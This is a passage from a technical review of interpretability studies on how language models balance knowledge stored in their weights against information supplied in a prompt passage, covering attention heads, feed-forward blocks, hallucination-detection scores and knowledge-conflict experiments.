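At least for Qwen, the baseline makes it less likely that the late return of the stored answer comes from the last layers looking up the fact for the first time. If these layers mostly work with content already in the state, they don't normally do such a lookup. In a run with a passage, they could still bring the stored answer back if its content had formed in the middle layers and survived alongside the passage's. Otherwise they would have to retrieve it unusually late. They could do that by attending to the question's subject, but Wadhwa and colleagues' blocking experiments suggest that this attention matters little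 once the text contains the answer.

In ordinary recall, attention heads supply much of the information that determines the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined prompts of the form "*s* plays the sport of" and found three types of attention head that extract facts for the final position. Some attend to the subject, some to the words for the relation, and some to both. Heads that attend to the relation bring in many possible answers, such as the names of several sports, and the correct one scores highest because the contributions to it add up.

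An attention head can even store the association itself. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in layer 9 that passes the country's name to the final position. When the researchers applied the head's weight matrix to a country's embedding that no feed-forward block had processed, the output still pointed to some capital cities. This supports Augenstein's suspicion that attention matrices store knowledge too.

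### Heads for memory and heads for context

The first studies of conflicts looked for separate heads behind each answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London." For each head in Pythia-1.4b, they took the vector $o$ that it adds to the last token's state and computed

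$$d = o \cdot (w_{\text{London}} - w_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

Heads with a positive value, called in-context heads, directly favour the city in the text, while those with a negative value, called memory heads, favour the remembered city.

Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, so that it counted against the remembered city instead of for it. The model then gave the text's city in 88 per cent of the 62,992 prompts and the remembered one in 4 per cent. Pushing the model towards the remembered city was harder. Yu and colleagues warned that these heads probably have other functions and that the mechanism might not generalize.

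*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of facts with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It used 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completed correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, the model preferred the false answer in 96 per cent of cases.

The stored answer first appeared at the subject, "iPhone", where the first feed-forward block roughly doubled its score, from an average of 0.9 to 1.93 in the second sentence. But attention was mostly responsible for writing both answers to the last position. All the most active heads attended to the supplied word, "Google", whichever answer they helped. Those that helped the stored answer mainly lowered the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". A head can therefore attend to a supplied word and still lower that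 word's score, so attention to a passage is a poor measure of how much the passage supports the final answer.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) later found, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, that even the direction of a head's influence can change. They switched off parts of a small Gemma model in two kinds of conflict, one where a single sentence stated the false capital and one where a coherent paragraph argued for it. The table shows the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points, when they removed one of four influential heads.

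| Head removed | Text's answer, one sentence | Text's answer, paragraph | Stored answer, one sentence | Stored answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | up 18 | up 4 | down 3 | down 3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | up 16 | up 8 | down 4 | down 4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | up 13 | down 17 | down 8 | up 9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | up 11 | down 13 | down 3 | up 7 |

Removing any of the four made the text's answer more likely with the single sentence, but removing two of them made it less likely with the paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that heads contribute to both sources and that their role depends on what they receive from earlier layers. They compared their method with PH3, an earlier method that finds and prunes separate "memory heads" and "context heads", and found that PH3 worked much less reliably beyond one-sentence conflicts.

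Some of the reversal may have a simpler cause. The paragraph made the model almost certain of the false answer, leaving the stored answer with a probability of only about 0.03. Damaging the model can easily raise that probability but can hardly lower it. This would also explain why removing nearly any attention or feed-forward block raised the stored answer's probability when the paragraph was present and lowered it when there was no conflict. It can't explain everything, because removing the first two heads in the table still strengthened the text's answer.

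Combining edits was unreliable too. Switching off the single best head for the stored answer raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Changes in early heads alter the input to later ones, so Li and colleagues run the model twice. They save the outputs of a few heads in an undisturbed first run and add scaled copies of those outputs in the second.

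*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) traces named entities through the layers with a probe that can target any entity in the prompt. It also reports that distinct sets of heads move stored and contextual knowledge between tokens. This is compatible with the previous finding if each prompt has separate routes for the two sources but a given head doesn't always serve the same source. The study also found that conflicting knowledge left a trace across the layers, while knowledge on which both sources agreed built up gradually. These results call for some caution because the probe uses special marker tokens and a small trained addition to the model's weights, which alter the computation it reads.

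The part of the network where the two answers become distinguishable varies less than the heads involved. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models from four families and applied the logit lens at the last token. In every family, the scores of the remembered and the supplied city separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Because of the lens's limits, this result shows when the preference becomes readable as a word, not when the model forms it.

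### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure both sources inside a model. It aimed to detect hallucinations in replies where the retrieved documents were accurate and relevant, so poor retrieval could not explain unsupported statements. The main analysis used Llama-2-7B-chat and the replies in RAGTruth.

The *external context score* starts from attention. For a generated token $n$ and a head $h$ in layer $l$, it selects the set $I$ of context tokens that receive the most attention, the top 10 per cent. It then averages their final-layer states and compares the average with the final-layer state of the generated token:

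$$E^{l,h}_n = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x^L_j,\; x^L_n\right)$$

A high score means that the head attended to words whose states resemble the state of the word the model has just produced.

The *parametric knowledge score* starts from the feed-forward blocks. It applies the logit lens to the state before and after the block in layer $l$ and measures how far the decoded word distribution has moved:

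$$P^l_n = \operatorname{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution before the block, $q$ is the distribution after it, and $m$ is their average. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. Both scores are averages over all tokens in a reply.

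Suppose that the prompt contains the passage in which Townshend burns the guitar, and that only two words are possible. Before a late feed-forward block, "Hendrix" has a probability of 0.2 and "Townshend" 0.8. After it, the values are 0.8 and 0.2. The average distribution is (0.5, 0.5), and the first sum is

$$0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx -0.264 + 0.542 = 0.278$$

The second sum has the same value, so the score is 0.278. The table compares this case with three others.

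| What the block does | Hendrix, Townshend before | Hendrix, Townshend after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the stored answer ahead | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.278 |
| Puts the text's answer ahead | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.278 |
| Strengthens the text's answer, already ahead | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.091 |
| Strengthens the stored answer, already almost certain | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.9987, 0.0013 | 0.007 |

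The first two cases have the same score, although the block favours a different source in each. In the last case, the block multiplies the odds of "Hendrix" by about 16, as in the first, but the score is almost 40 times smaller. The parametric knowledge score therefore measures how much a block changes the prediction. It measures stored knowledge only if we assume that feed-forward blocks supply that knowledge.

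### The link with hallucination

In 1,006 of Llama's 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher for truthful replies than for hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger in *copying heads*, whose weights favor reproducing the attended token (the correlation across heads was 0.41). The parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated replies, especially in the later layers, though the differences were so small that the researchers multiplied them by ten million to plot them.

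Nearly every head shows the first effect, which suggests that it is weak evidence about what any individual head does. A reply that keeps to the documents repeats their words and ideas, so its final states will resemble theirs almost regardless of which tokens a head selects. The score may mostly reflect this resemblance.

Sun, Zang and colleagues also tested whether the heads were attending to the wrong part of the document. They took hallucinated replies, found the part that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words, and had GPT-4o judge whether it was the relevant part. GPT-4o judged that it was in 77.5 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that in most of these hallucinations the model attended to the right text but lost the information later. They suggest that other heads may suppress copied words, much as GPT-2's heads lowered the score of "Google".

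To test for causes, they replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers. Separately, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Both changes made truthful replies less likely, and by more than the same changes to nearby heads or blocks, so truthful replies depend more on these parts than on their neighbours. The results are weaker evidence that these parts cause hallucinations in normal use, because a tenfold increase may put the model in a state it never otherwise reaches.

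ReDeEP adds the parametric knowledge scores of selected blocks and subtracts the external context scores of selected heads, each with a fitted weight. The next table compares the AUC of the better of its two versions with that of the best competing method for detecting hallucinated replies. Dolly is a second collection with accurate documents.

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other |
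|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The method did best in every case, though its lead was less than 0.02 for both Llama 2 models on RAGTruth. A companion method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward blocks when the score for a new token passes a threshold. This reduced hallucinations somewhat in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Because the method changes the heads and the feed-forward blocks together, the result doesn't show which change mattered.

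Another result fits poorly with the name "parametric knowledge score". When Llama could also answer correctly without the documents, its truthful replies had lower scores than its hallucinated ones. If the score measured the use of stored knowledge, it might well be highest when the model has the right answer stored. The lower scores would make sense if late feed-forward blocks change the prediction most when it is still unsettled.

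### What the scores can predict

*LLM Microscope* tested both scores for other purposes. The first was to predict from a model's internals whether its answer would be correct when the prompt had no passage. The researchers expected more use of stored knowledge to go with more confidence, almost the reverse of its role in ReDeEP. On TriviaQA, a classifier given only the parametric knowledge scores from all layers reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.77 across six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the AUCs for the five models tested were only 0.54 to 0.56, close to chance.

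Stored knowledge also matters on MMLU, so a direct measure of it should have worked better there. But the blocks only have to produce an option letter for a multiple-choice question, so the change in the word distribution may reflect the choice of a letter more than the recall of a fact. Logit-lens features, such as the uncertainty of each layer's prediction, gave AUCs of 0.71 to 0.94 on the same exam.

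The second test concerned the quality of a passage. The researchers gave four models the same question with a correct passage and with one in which a language model had replaced the right answer. They then computed

$$\Psi = \text{ECS} - \lambda\,\text{PKS}$$

where ECS and PKS are the two scores averaged over heads, layers and tokens, and $\lambda$ brings them to the same scale. The value was higher for the correct passage in 79 per cent of cases on average. For correct against irrelevant passages, the figure was 84 per cent. When the researchers asked the models how confident they were, the stated confidence was higher with the correct passage than with the altered one in only about 20 per cent of cases. This looks worse than guessing, but the measure counts ties as failures, and models may often state the same confidence twice.

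These results suggest that the model's internals react differently to true and false passages, which is useful in practice, but they don't show that the model relied more on the true passage. A false passage that conflicts with stored knowledge may produce more uncertainty and therefore larger changes in the late blocks. The study also found that the external context score varied little from layer to layer, so it can't be used to locate where supplied text enters the network. The parametric knowledge score was higher in later layers and at the start of the answer.

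### Feed-forward blocks and unfaithful answers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, measured feed-forward activity more directly. In each block of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they counted the share of neurons with a positive activation:

$$R^l = \frac{1}{d_m}\sum_{j=1}^{d_m} \mathbb{1}[a^l_j > 0]$$

where $a^l_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ and $d_m$ is the number of neurons. In layers 20 to 29, the share was higher for answers that contradicted the accompanying passage than for answers that agreed with it.

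To choose these answers, the researchers asked the model each question several times without the passage, took its most frequent answer, and checked it against the passage. The passages were accurate, so the "unfaithful" answers were mostly wrong memories and the "faithful" ones mostly right memories. Higher activity may therefore be associated with recalling something wrong, or with questions about less familiar subjects, rather than specifically with ignoring the passage.

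Causal evidence comes from switching off the feed-forward blocks in the eight layers with the largest gaps. This made the unfaithful answers less likely, as the memory account predicts. But the researchers also measured the correct answer's perplexity, which is how unlikely the model finds it.

| Model | Perplexity of the correct answer without the passage | With the passage | Similarity of replies to the passage's answer |
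|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 28.4 | 7.4 | 0.81 |
| Eight blocks switched off | 261.9 | 46.9 | 0.63 |
| Blocks switched off, then further training | Infinite | 1.6 | 0.91 |

Switching off the blocks made the correct answer's perplexity about nine times as high without the passage and about six times as high with it. When the passage was in the prompt, the replies also moved further from its answer. If these blocks only supplied stored knowledge, switching them off should have helped the model follow the text, or at least done no harm. They seem to do something the model also needs when the prompt contains the answer.

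Not all the measurements agree. Across six collections of questions, the model with the blocks switched off and no further training gave the passage's answer 68.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for the unaltered model. Switching off the blocks evidently damaged the model's probabilities without always making its answers worse.

The full method also trains the model by rewarding it for using the passage, and this training accounts for most of the method's success. With the training alone, the model gave the passage's answer 69.5 per cent of the time and its remembered answer 7.0 per cent. Suppressing the feed-forward blocks as well lowered the rate of remembered answers to 6.2 per cent and left the rate of passage answers unchanged. When Huang and colleagues suppressed attention blocks instead, the model gave the passage's answer 68.4 per cent of the time and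 its remembered answer 6.8 per cent, so the feed-forward blocks were the better target by only about a percentage point.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also links attention to context and feed-forward blocks to memory. To make a model answer from the text when it would otherwise answer from memory, the researchers increased attention to the answer's words and replaced the outputs of the most important "memory" feed-forward blocks with averages. Like ReDeEP's companion method, this changes both kinds of block together, so it can steer a model without establishing which source each kind carries.

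### Do the last layers restore stored knowledge?

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on the late layers in *LFD* (Layer Fused Decoding). They ran Llama-2-7B on a question and a document, with and without the words that supplied the answer, and compared the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at the last prompt token. The outputs were similar in layers 1 to 14. Their similarity fell through layers 15 to 26, then rose by up to 0.1 in layers 27 to 32. The share of attention that went to the answer's words peaked at layer 21 and declined afterwards.

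They interpret the middle layers as where the model takes in supplied facts and the last six layers as where it uses stored knowledge. The claim about the middle layers is well supported. The similarity that fell in those layers was between the outputs of feed-forward blocks, so the result also shows that these blocks respond to supplied facts.

The second half is less certain. Once a model has retrieved the answer, it needs to attend to it less, and Sun, Xie and colleagues accept that the last layers may be processing what the model has already taken from the text. Those layers may also do similar work in both runs because the replies start similarly. Both runs also include the document, apart from the deleted words, so the rise in similarity isn't a return to the no-context state.

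Their decoding method tests the idea indirectly. If the last layers override the text, adding an earlier layer's prediction to the final one should help. The method picks the layer in the second half of the network whose feed-forward block changes the decoded word distribution least, using the same calculation as ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score. It then adds that layer's log-probabilities to the final layer's, for words that are already plausible under the final layer's prediction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

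| Model | Final layer only | With a random intermediate layer | With the selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.5 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

On Natural Questions, the selected layer helped every model, but by at most 2.3 percentage points. In three of the four models, a random layer gave more than half of the gain, so part of the benefit may come from averaging two predictions. A random layer harmed the fourth, DeepSeek. With the selected layer, DeepSeek also had the largest gain on any collection, from 26.1 to 42.9 per cent on questions that combine facts from several documents. If the last layers regularly replaced supplied answers with stored ones, the gains on Natural Questions would probably be larger, but the final layer still contributes to the combined prediction and could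 hide some of the effect.

Two states can also become more alike when later blocks restore nothing. Suppose the state in a middle layer is $(1, 0)$ for the question alone and $(0, 1)$ with the passage, so their cosine is 0. If later blocks add $(3, 3)$ to both, the states become $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$, and the cosine rises to 0.96, but the representation shift is still $(-1, 1)$. Subtracting an average over many questions removes what the blocks add to every state, but not what they add in both runs for a particular question, such as support for an answer that both sources give. Yeh and Li's probes scaled states to length 1, so the distances between states could shrink for this reason.

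The residual stream offers a way to separate these cases. Let $\Delta^m$ be the shift at a middle layer $m$, and let $\delta A^l$ and $\delta F^l$ be the differences between the two runs in what each later attention and feed-forward block adds at the last token. The final shift is then

$$\Delta^L = \Delta^m + \sum_{l=m+1}^{L}\left(\delta A^l + \delta F^l\right)$$

A block undoes part of the earlier shift only if its difference $\delta$ points against $\Delta^m$, making $\delta \cdot \Delta^m$ negative. Computing this product for every late block would show whether attention or the feed-forward blocks cause the return, or whether the shift stays the same while the states around it grow. Even a block that undoes the shift might only be removing traces of the passage's topic or format. For conflicts and hard questions, where the stored and supplied answers differ, a researcher could check whether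 $\delta$ also raises the stored answer's score and whether removing $\delta$ from the run changes the reply.

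## How relevance, conflict and length change the result

Some of the disagreement between the three views may come from testing models on different kinds of text. Yeh and Li base the confirmation view on relevant passages, many of which agree with the model's stored knowledge. The evidence for the takeover view comes mostly from false or irrelevant text, and most of the evidence for a separate signal comes from false text with an instruction to follow or ignore it. A model could keep its answer when a passage agrees with it, copy a false passage when the prompt doesn't warn against it, and switch between stored knowledge and the passage when told to. The three views are therefore largely compatible as accounts of what models answer.

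The confirmation and takeover views still differ on what happens inside the model. If a false passage precedes a question and there is no special instruction, the confirmation view implies that the last layers favour the stored answer, while the takeover view implies that recall plays little part.

### Three regimes of conflict

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* applies the idea of different conditions to knowledge conflicts. It starts from two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time after researchers swapped a name in an existing passage. In the other, models adopted the false answer about 96 per cent of the time when the passage was fluent and written for the purpose. The paper argues that such results are comparable only within the same *regime*, and it distinguishes three:

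- *Single-source updating* (Regime 1). The prompt contains a document and a question, and nothing brings up the model's own answer. The quality of the document, such as its coherence, should matter most.
- *Competitive integration* (Regime 2). The model has already given its own answer when it receives a document that contradicts it. How well the model knows the fact should matter most.
- *Task-appropriate selection* (Regime 3). The instructions specify which source to use, and this should matter more than anything else.

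All three regimes involve text that conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. The framework therefore can't test the confirmation view on text that agrees with that knowledge, where the view is most plausible.

The study used 450 questions from PopQA, split into three equal groups by their subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, it added one confident false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. For Regime 2, the conversation included the model's own earlier answer as its previous turn. For Regime 3, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use either only the document or only the model's own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of times each model gave the false answer.

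| Model | Document alone: obscure facts | Document alone: famous facts | After own answer: obscure facts | After own answer: famous facts | Told to use the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 100 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 | 100 | 71 |
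| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 | 100 | 51 |

The results best supported the prediction for Regime 3. The instruction changed the rate by 29 to 94 percentage points, although DeepSeek still followed the document most of the time when told not to.

In Regime 2, four models clearly resisted the document more on famous facts, as predicted. Gemini's effect was small and was no longer significant when the analysis counted replies that gave neither answer as a separate outcome. DeepSeek's low rates are also harder to interpret, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. Overall, it followed the document in 53 per cent of cases and kept its own answer in about 21 per cent.

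Under the framework, fame should make little difference in Regime 1. This held for four models but not for Llama. In most of the 60 cases where Llama did not give the document's false answer, it had answered correctly without the document. A few of the false answers were also absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. These results do not test the main claim about Regime 1, that the quality of the document decides the outcome, because every document was the same kind of sentence.

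The comparison between Regimes 1 and 2 has two further weaknesses. First, the Regime 2 prompt adds the words "New source disagrees", so the regimes differ in more than the structure of the conversation. Second, the Regime 2 prompt contains the model's earlier answer, so a model that keeps this answer may be copying it rather than recalling it from its weights. The effect of fame suggests that recall plays some part, since the earlier answer is in the prompt for both obscure and famous facts. The runs in which the model was told to use stored knowledge give clearer evidence of recall, because their prompts contain only the false answer. In those runs, Llama followed the document for 56 per cent of obscure facts and 27 per cent of famous ones.

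### What counts as certainty

Page views stand in for how often a fact appeared in training, but they don't measure a particular model's confidence in it. Without a document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so a model may have had no firm answer for many obscure facts. In a version of Regime 2 where the user merely reminded the model of its answer, Llama adopted the false answer for 83 per cent of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57 per cent of those it had got right. The main analysis didn't control for whether the model had originally answered correctly.

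The study also used the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of whether the facts about it are settled. The number of edits was unrelated to page views and didn't predict resistance. Augenstein describes a more direct measure, *semantic entropy*, which is how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, but concludes that the field still needs better measures of conflict within a model's memory.

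Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts about capitals, which belong to Regime 1, provide a check on the effect of fame. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the remembered capital clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries, so Llama 4 is not the only exception to the Regime 1 prediction. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. They may have trained on so much text that they have learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or word frequency in public text may be a poor guide to their training data.

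The wording of the question had a much larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. Neither wording specifies which source to use, so the three regimes leave out at least one powerful influence.

The study's own evidence is all behavioural, drawn only from the text that models returned in 9,970 calls. Its suggested mechanisms come from other papers. The closest evidence from models' internals is Minder and colleagues' work with paired instructions, which corresponds to Regime 3.

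### Two meanings of concentration

Hidden states can become "concentrated" in two different ways. They can gather near the no-context state, as Yeh and Li found for relevant text at the final layer. Alternatively, each state can become *sparse*, which means that a small share of its entries accounts for most of its size. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied sparsity in the final-layer state at the last prompt token. Their main measure is *top-k energy*:

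$$E_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Here $T_k$ contains the $k$ per cent of entries with the largest absolute values. *Hoyer sparsity* compares the sum of the absolute values, $\|h\|_1$, with the ordinary length, $\|h\|_2$:

$$\text{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|h\|_1/\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is different from zero. *Effective rank* treats the squared entries as shares of a whole, $p_i = h_i^2/\sum_j h_j^2$, and estimates what fraction of the dimensions is in use:

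$$\text{EffRank}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

A sparser state has higher top-k energy and Hoyer sparsity but lower effective rank. The table gives the values for states with four entries.

| State | Energy in the top 25% | Hoyer sparsity | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| (1, 1, 1, −3) | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
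| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

To study conflict, Jin and colleagues compared true statements with altered versions, such as one in which an equation shows the equality of "9 expressions" instead of two. In Qwen2.5-3B, the altered statements raised top-5-per-cent energy by about 0.06 and Hoyer sparsity by 0.04, and lowered effective rank by 0.03. The differences were highly significant, and larger Qwen and Llama models showed similar changes.

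However, the prompt for conflicts requires the model to judge whether the statement is true or false, so the two conditions may differ in sparsity only because the model is about to output "True" in one and "False" in the other.

In another test, they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour mangoes are on the inside, after one of four short texts. Top-5-per-cent energy was 0.57 after a true statement about the colour of bananas, 0.58 after one about the capital of Canada, 0.60 after a false statement about bananas, and 0.76 after a single random word. The false statement made little difference, but it was about bananas, so it didn't contradict the model's stored knowledge about mangoes. The effective ranks reported for this test are unreliable, because the value after the true statement about bananas is 0.67, while the formula gives at most about 0.35 when 5 per cent of the entries hold 57 per cent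 of the energy.

To test the effect of length, Jin and colleagues used LongReason, a dataset whose background text can grow from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens while the question stays the same. Longer backgrounds made the hidden states sparser in the final layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, but made little difference in the middle layers. The study had no control with neutral filler of the same length, so the effect may come from length alone or from the extra material the model has to search.

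### Why sparsity does not indicate stored knowledge

The sparsity measures can't show that longer or conflicting text makes a model fall back on a compact stored answer, because they don't depend on which entries are large or whether they are positive or negative. In the earlier three-axis example, the state $(10, 2, 0)$ gives "Hendrix" and the state $(10, 0, 2)$ gives "Townshend", but all three measures have the same values for both. The study would have needed the state for the question alone, or at least the stored answer's unembedding vector, to show movement towards that answer, and it used neither.

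The available evidence fits the opposite interpretation at least as well. Zhao and colleagues measured the skew of hidden states during conflicts and found that a few entries dominated more when the model followed the text. Jin and colleagues themselves link sparsity to unfamiliar input, which would make a sparse state a sign that the model lacks well-learned knowledge of the input. They trained small models from scratch on artificial facts. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, top-5-per-cent energy after 2,500 steps was 29.6 per cent for memorized facts and 30.1 per cent for the hardest new ones. The smaller models showed no clear pattern.

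The relationship is also weak for individual questions. Across thousands of maths problems, the correlation between difficulty and top-5-per-cent energy at the final layer was 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.13 in the 3-billion-parameter version. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 8 of the smaller model.

### Longer contexts and stored answers

The models' answers provide better evidence about length. *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored knowledge matters more as the prompt grows, using questions about names that several people or works share. When asked for Wang Nan's occupation, for example, Mistral-7B consistently answered that she is a table tennis player. One passage in the test described her, and another described a speed skater of the same name.

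One experiment used 300 cases for each of two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in which the model always gave the same answer without a passage. A passage that either agreed or conflicted with this stored answer was then inserted into increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The models gave the passage's answer less often when it conflicted with their own than when it agreed, and in Llama this gap grew to as much as 10 percentage points in longer contexts. When the passage conflicted, the share of replies giving the stored answer also rose with length. These figures leave out replies that matched neither the passage nor the stored answer.

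The growing gap doesn't require stored knowledge to become stronger. Suppose that a model finds the passage with probability $r$ and otherwise answers from memory, giving its usual answer with probability $m$. It then gives the passage's answer with probability $r + (1-r)m$ when the two agree and $r$ when they conflict, so the gap is

$$(1-r)\,m$$

With $m = 0.9$, the gap is about 2 points when the model finds the passage 98 per cent of the time and 9 points when it finds the passage 90 per cent of the time. The gap can therefore grow just because the model gets worse at finding the passage in a long text, which is a well-known problem. The "conflicting" passages were true statements about someone else, so a model that kept to the table tennis player was not necessarily rejecting the passage.

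Fu and colleagues also tried STRING, which changes how a model represents distances between tokens so that it can use distant text more easily. STRING improved answers that depended on the text but made the models worse at answering from memory when the text was irrelevant or unhelpful. This fits the idea that the text and the model's memory compete, although it doesn't show in which layers they do so.

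Another test required the model to combine stored knowledge with the context. It had to name the favourite thing of a certain book's author, which meant recalling who wrote the book and then finding the relevant sentence in a long text that also gave the favourite things of three other people. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when the question didn't require recall. The 70-billion-parameter version did little better, at 75 per cent, while Qwen2.5 improved from 77 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 99 per cent with 72 billion.

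When the text mentioned no other people's favourite things, the largest Qwen model scored 64 per cent with replies capped at 32 tokens and 94 per cent with a cap of 64 tokens. Its replies often began with a statement that the text did not contain the answer, then gave the answer. In such cases, the hidden state at the last prompt token would look like a refusal even though the model goes on to use the text.

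Fouilhé and colleagues found that much shorter additions of unrelated text have no consistent effect. They put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question. This raised the rate of following the false statement from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. A coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. The effect therefore depends on the content of the added text as well as its length.

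### From one answer to a distribution of answers

Most of these studies record one answer for each question. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead samples 100 answers to each question across 20 paraphrases. This separates cases that a single answer, or even a measure of overall uncertainty, could not distinguish. With three options, for example, the probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have almost the same entropy, about 1.37 bits, but the first has two equally likely top answers and the second has one clear favorite.

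KScope uses a series of statistical tests to check whether most replies are invalid, whether the valid ones look like random guessing, and then which answers stand out from the rest. It then assigns one of five labels: consistently correct, consistently wrong, split between answers that include the correct one, split between wrong answers, or *absent*, where the model guesses or mostly gives no valid reply.

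Xiao and colleagues applied this to nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four collections of three-option questions, two medical and two general. A supporting passage increased the share of consistently correct questions for every model and collection. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and smallest on Hemonc, which compares cancer treatments. But passages sometimes also increased the share of absent knowledge, as with Gemma on Natural Questions. The researchers suspect that the passages' length caused this.

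*KScope* found that length was among the features that best predicted whether a passage would make a model consistently correct. Shorter summaries that kept the facts and the question's key words helped, except when the model had been consistently wrong. For those questions, describing the source as credible and telling the model to prefer the source to its memory (a Regime 3 instruction) helped more. Together, the two changes raised the success rate by an average of 4.3 percentage points. *KScope* tested only supporting passages, so it doesn't show how false or irrelevant text changes the distribution.

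These results describe outputs, not hidden states, but they suggest a better way to test the confirmation view. Yeh and Li's "easy" group can include questions that a model answers correctly only half the time, and their "hard" group mixes consistent errors with guesses. Researchers could instead sort questions by KScope's labels and measure the representation shift in each group. If relevant text acts as confirmation, the shift should be smallest for questions the model consistently answers correctly. For questions it consistently answers incorrectly, the shift should depend on whether the passage corrects the answer.

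### The conditions compared

The table summarizes the evidence on four kinds of text. No study measured all four in the same model with the same prompts. The categories also overlap, since a long text can agree or conflict with the model's stored knowledge.

| Text | Shift in the hidden state | Effect on the output | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Small at the final layer compared with random text, larger in the middle layers (Yeh and Li, who pool easy and hard questions) | Tuned models keep 73 to 95 per cent of their correct answers, and confidence often rises | Moderate for the small shift, weak for the claim that the answer comes from stored knowledge |
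| Conflicting | A readable trace of the conflict in the middle layers; final states that are somewhat sparser | Four of five recent models follow a lone false sentence at least 94 per cent of the time, but instructions can reverse this | Strong for the output; moderate that the stored answer remains recoverable, because interventions often restore it |
| Irrelevant | The largest final-layer shift in tuned models, mostly missing in base models | Tuned models often refuse questions they could answer, while base models mostly keep their answers | Strong for the link between shift and refusal, weak for irrelevance as a separate cause of the shift |
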